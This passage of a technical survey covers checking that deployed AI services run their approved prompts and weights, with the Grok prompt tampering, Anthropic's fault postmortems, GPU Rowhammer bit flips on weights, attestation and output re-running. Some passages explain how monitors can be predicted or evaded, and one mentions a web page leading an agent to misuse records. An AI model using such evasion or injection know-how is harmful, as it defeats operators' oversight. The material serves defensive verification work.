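The low overhead is plausible because each manifest is tiny, but the reliability results need more explanation. A correct signature check should reject practically every forged signature, and clear rules should reject every call that breaks them, yet 0.6 to 1.3 percent of the bad manifests got through in the four applications. About a fifth of verifications failed at every workload size, which the researchers link partly to delays in telling verifiers that a key was no longer valid.

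Most of the workloads were artificial. The published list of settings still has placeholders for the signature method and the number of repetitions, details other researchers would need to repeat the measurements.

A valid signature on a call shows that the request passed the operator's rules and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the agent had a good reason to make the call. If a malicious web page leads the agent to read a customer's records, and the rules allow this, the system will sign that request like any other.

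## 2024–2026: when the files match and the running AI service does not

A file check can pass on every machine while users get a service that nobody intended. The service may receive its settings from somewhere other than a file, the approved code may contain a fault, or the weights may change after the host has loaded them. In 2025, an unauthorized change to a system prompt and a series of infrastructure faults affected chatbots from two large AI companies. That year, researchers also altered models' weights in GPU memory in a laboratory. Hardware attestation and tests of the service's answers each cover a different part of what a file check misses.

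### The change to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make the chatbot give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software, got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

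xAI did not identify the person or explain how they avoided the review. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of who edited its prompt.

The company announced three controls. It started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to incidents at any hour. Outsiders can now read these prompts, but they can't confirm that the running service uses them. The response team can act only after Grok has given bad answers.

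A file check would have missed the change if the prompt was stored in a database, and xAI did not say where it was stored. If the prompt was in a file listed in a manifest, random checks averaging one an hour would have had a 95 percent chance of finding the edit within three hours.

An operator can cover both cases by having the serving code check the prompt's hash before each use, as Arif and colleagues recommend for templates. Hashing two kilobytes takes about a microsecond. Many prompts include text that varies, such as the date or the user's name, so the manifest should list the hash of the fixed text and state what the variable parts may contain. The ordinary file check then has to confirm that the serving code still includes the prompt check.

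Two months later Grok posted replies containing Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced them to a 7 July update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. Someone who read only the published prompt would not have seen that change. If the update went through the normal release process, its hashes would have matched the new manifest too.

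### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the faults to the company's own infrastructure and gives no indication of an intruder.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers made this worse. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected far more than others.

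Hashing the servers' files would not have revealed this, because each server could have had exactly the files approved for it. To detect it, the operator would have needed to record which configuration answered each request and compare it with the one that should have answered it.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Hashing would have caught this only if the deployed setting differed from the approved one. Because Anthropic deployed the bad setting itself, a manifest for that release would probably have listed it.

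The third fault was in the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip. In late August Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word. The code used a fast approximate method of finding the most probable words, and the fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault until the new code removed that workaround.

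File hashes could not have revealed the compiler fault, because the source code and the compiler were both the intended versions. Even an independent rebuild would have produced the same faulty program. The error occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, and it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing outputs from the two kinds of hardware could have exposed the fault.

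Anthropic's own tests missed much of the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Even though no hash was wrong, engineers could have used manifests to sort the complaints by release if each answer's record had included the version number of the manifest in force.

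Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026, involving three changes to the company's coding tool and related products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another contained a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The third added a line to the system prompt limiting most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

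Unlike the prompt change at xAI, this one had the company's approval, so a signed manifest would have listed it. The dates in the two accounts show how long each fault lasted.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Misconfigured word selection | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
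| Compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms. Hourly checks would find a lasting edit to a listed file in about an hour, but these faults lasted for days or weeks because there was no wrong file to find.

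### Bit flips in GPU memory

The weights can also change in a GPU's memory while the file on disk stays the same. On some memory chips, intensive access to one area can flip bits in a neighboring one, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker needed to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and the memory's error correction was off.

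Researchers attacked five image classifiers by flipping a single bit. Average accuracy across the models fell from 71.3 percent to 0.08 percent in the worst of 50 attempts on each. Two other bit flips had almost no effect because they changed less important digits of a weight. By contrast, in the 16-bit format used here, flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.131 becomes about 8,585.

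Checking the file would not detect either kind of flip. Hashing the weights as they arrive in GPU memory, as Sentry does, would miss a bit that flips later. A monitor that rehashed the weights in GPU memory at random times would find both kinds, because the altered bit stays there until something overwrites it or the service reloads the model.

The main defense in 2025 was error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on stopped their attack. Error correction used about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. They saw no bit flips on an A100, a data-center GPU with a different type of memory, though they could not say exactly why.

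Error correction alone is no longer enough on such workstation GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack that causes more errors than error correction can repair. OSG (2026), a research-computing group, relays NVIDIA's advice to keep error correction on and combine it with other protections. Operators should restrict what the GPU can access in the host's memory, review who shares each GPU, and use data-center products where security matters most. They should also watch for unexpected GPU resets and memory errors, since a rise in corrected errors could warn of an attack before any weight changes.

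### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It lets the user's device refuse to send a request, whereas a monitor normally raises an alarm after something has gone wrong.

1. Apple builds a software image for its servers and adds its measurements to a public log that allows new entries but no deletions. According to Apple's text, as ComputerBase reproduces it, the log covers all code on the servers, and Apple publishes every production image for outside inspection.
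2. A server starts from one of these images. Its security chip measures the software and signs a report.
3. The user's device compares the report with the public log.
4. If the log contains the server's software, the device encrypts the request for that server. Otherwise it sends nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes this rule as a cryptographic restriction on which servers the device will communicate with.

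If an engineer at Apple wanted to run an image that saved users' questions, Apple would have to add the image to the log, because devices would otherwise refuse to use the server. Researchers could then find the code that saved the questions, but they would have to notice it, and devices would accept the logged image even if no one had examined it.

The device checks the server's measurement before every request, but that measurement was taken when the server loaded its software. An intruder who later exploited a fault in memory could leave that measurement unchanged. Apple tries to make this harder by limiting what anyone can do to a running server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage, and rules out loading more software to extend such access.

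Users of the original design have to trust Apple for the chip as well as the software. The security company Trail of Bits objected that Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)). If Apple misused those keys, it could sign a report for software that was not running. The public log would not expose this, because the false report would name a logged image.

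In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, which Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes as the system's first use outside Apple's own buildings. CIO Dive reports that the servers there combine Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For any component that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent companies must attest to the software, according to InfoQ (2026). Stealing signing keys from only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google would therefore not be enough to fake the evidence. This partly answers the objection from Trail of Bits, although Apple still decides which software to approve.

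### Confidential GPUs

The NVIDIA GPUs in this service use confidential computing, in which hardware protects a program's data from the owner of the machine. NVIDIA says Apple uses its Blackwell generation. An operator who rents such a machine needs separate evidence for the processor and the GPU.

An Intel processor with this feature, called TDX, measures the initial contents of a virtual machine when the host creates it. It also has four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend later, as in a Trusted Platform Module. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings when it starts. On request, it uses a key unique to that chip to sign these measurements together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values signed by NVIDIA.

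| Hardware | What it measures | When | Chip maker to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | The server's software | As the server loads it | Apple |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, and anything its software adds | At creation and whenever software adds an entry | Intel |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | The GPU's firmware and settings | When the GPU starts | NVIDIA |
| Google Titan | The server's startup firmware | When the server starts | Google |

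A GPU's signed report doesn't identify the model in its memory. To cover the weights and the system prompt, the operator has to write software that hashes them before use and adds the hashes to one of the Intel registers. The verifier can trust these entries only if the initial measurement shows that the approved version of this software made them. If an intruder changes the prompt afterwards, the register doesn't change.

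Confidential GPUs also make the Rowhammer attack on weights harder. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA assigns a whole confidential GPU to one customer, so an attacker can't share its memory with the victim. An intruder already inside the customer's virtual machine would not face that obstacle.

### RealmEye

Confidential hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the hypervisor, the software layer beneath it, which may be hostile. This also blocks several of the monitors described earlier, because they read the memory from the hypervisor. An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine through the network can then hide from those monitors.

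*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for Arm's version of this technology. It adds the monitor to the small trusted program that manages the protected virtual machines and can read their memory. The virtual machine stays frozen during each scan, so an intruder can't move or restore anything. The monitor encrypts its results for the owner.

The hypervisor could still warn an intruder of a scan. RealmEye therefore has a mode in which the trusted program chooses the scan times itself. The hypervisor makes the same call each time it starts the virtual machine, and nothing in the call shows whether a scan will follow. 00SEVen, an earlier system for AMD processors, sends each scan request through the hypervisor, which can see when the request arrives.

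In tests with a real rootkit, Diamorphine, RealmEye found a process that the rootkit had hidden from the usual tools and both system calls it had redirected. It raised no false alarms on a clean system. Qu and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator because no commercial hardware with the Arm feature was available. The simulator did not model the processor's caches, so the measured times are a poor guide to the speed on a real server.

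Scan times may also be easier to detect than the design assumes. Listing 50 processes took about 1.2 million processor cycles, while checking the table of system calls took 192 million. A hypervisor that timed each call could probably recognize the longer scans afterwards. It could then predict the next one if the intervals were regular, so the trusted program should randomize the intervals.

RealmEye's two tests check the kernel for signs of a rootkit and would not detect an altered system prompt. The same memory access could let a monitor hash the prompt or the weights if it knew where to find them. Hashing weights in a separate GPU's memory would require another method.

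### Re-running a sample of recorded work

A monitor can also check the service's answers. It reruns a recorded request with the approved model and settings, then compares the new output with the one the user received. The monitor needs its own trusted copy of the model, but it doesn't need to read the server's files.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a design for such a system for a treaty between rival countries. One country wants evidence of how the other uses its AI chips, and the other wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret.

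1. Devices on the network cables hash the data going into and out of the AI servers. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country.
2. The operator keeps the data itself, or a way to reproduce it.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to an isolated facility at the same site, and loses the challenge if the data is missing or has a different hash.
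5. Computers that each side trusts separately run the work again and compare their findings.
6. If they agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides.

The inspectors receive the hashes before they choose a sample, so the operator can't later replace an unfavorable record. This solves much of the timing problem, because an intruder who restores a file before the next check still can't take back an answer the service has already sent.

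Exact repetition is difficult because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya lists what the operator has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the quantized form the service used
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions and any custom code
- the number of requests processed together at each step

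Only the last of these, a single whole number, changes during normal operation. With this record, other hardware can imitate the original calculation and its rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of four billion weights, but the program was a proof of concept, not yet optimized for speed.

The chance of finding a wrong output follows the same formula as sampling blocks of a file. Re-running 300 randomly chosen outputs gives a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of all outputs. For a fault that affects 0.1 percent, the same chance requires re-running 3,000. These numbers don't depend on the size of the service, so larger services need to re-run a smaller share of their outputs.

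Applied to the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers in 2025, the formula gives these chances:

| Where and when | Share of requests | 300 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, worst hour | 16% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Anthropic, at first | 0.8% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 42% | 99.6% |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 0.12% | under 1.2% |

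These chances assume that re-running a misrouted request gives a visibly different result. The monitor has to use the configuration that should have handled the request, because using the one in the server's own record would repeat the mistake and produce a match. A monitor with the same chips and compiler as the server might also reproduce the compiler fault, so some repeat runs should use a different implementation.

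For a service that handles a million requests a day, repeating 300 of them takes 0.03 percent as much computing as the day's work, or 0.3 percent if imitating the original hardware takes ten times as much computing. The company must also store users' conversations for later inspection, which may be a larger burden if it has strict privacy rules.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to show anyone the data, because it lets the operator prove that a stated calculation produced a given output without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word fragments. At that speed, one GPU could produce about 107 proofs a day, so 300 a day would need three GPUs. Longer answers need many passes, so proving them would take far more GPU time.

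A mismatch could come from an intruder, a wrong entry in the record or a hardware error, and Cankaya wants the two countries to agree in advance on how to investigate. The network devices also need testing, and a dishonest operator might try to send data around them.

### Tests of which model answers

An outsider usually can't obtain such records, but can send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then use statistics to decide whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The outsider needs either the model's weights or a trusted set of earlier answers.

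In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test that compares a service's answers with those of the published model. With an average of 10 answers to each question, it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or retraining, about 77 percent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since a company may have quantized the model openly to save money.

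A simplified test shows why detecting an altered model can take so many answers. Suppose the approved model outputs "blue" in response to a question half the time, and an altered version does so 40 percent of the time. To detect the alteration 95 percent of the time, with a false alarm in 5 percent of tests, the monitor needs about 265 answers. If the altered version outputs "blue" 49 percent of the time, the monitor needs about 27,000, because a difference one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect.

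The test is much stronger when the verifier knows the random seed the service used. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and the seed lets the verifier work out almost exactly which tokens it should have chosen. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues used this to detect 4-bit quantization almost without error from 300 tokens of output. Cankaya suggests this kind of test for cases where exact repetition is not practical.

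The next table compares the methods on one example. An intruder alters an AI service for ten minutes, which affects every answer in that time. The service receives a million requests a day, spread evenly, and has 131 gigabytes of weights. The statistical test is the "blue" example with the 40 percent version, and the monitor runs it at random times, once an hour on average.

| Check | Work per day | Chance of detection | False alarms |
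|---|---|---|---|
| Hash all files at random times, hourly on average | 26 minutes of disk reading | 15% | Almost none, if the manifest is up to date |
| Re-run 300 random requests from the day's records | 0.03% of the computing, or more if repetition is slow | 88% | Almost none, if repetition is exact |
| Ask 265 questions at random times, hourly on average | 0.6% of the requests | 15% | 1.2 a day |

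Re-running works best because the records preserve evidence from the whole day. The statistical test has the same timing problem as the file check, and it also produces false alarms. Asking 553 questions each time would reduce false alarms to about one every six weeks, but double the work. However, a customer can run the test without the operator's cooperation. The questions should look like ordinary requests, because a dishonest operator who recognized them could send them to the approved model.

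Hashing is still the best way to find a small, lasting change. One flipped bit in a file always changes the hash, but may not change any of the 300 answers. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would also pass both output tests unless the sample included that phrase.

### Published practice

AI companies have described some of their checks after things went wrong. Before the faults of 2025, Anthropic relied on standard tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users. Afterwards, it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. After the problems of 2026, it added a broad set of tests for every change to its coding tool's system prompt, and slower releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

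Neither account gives the interval between tests or the share of faults the tests detect. xAI's statement doesn't either, although round-the-clock monitoring implies that someone is always available to respond. Apple's rule is more specific and requires the device to check the server's software before sending it a request. Outside researchers can test that rule with Apple's published images and tools, and Apple pays for important findings.

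Official guidance mostly covers what to verify. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they release. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend hashes and signatures for the data used to train and run AI systems. An operator who followed both would know that the data and the model had arrived unaltered, but would still have to decide how often to check them on a working cluster. The payment card industry requires file comparisons at least weekly, but that rule was not designed for a service that can give millions of bad answers in a day.
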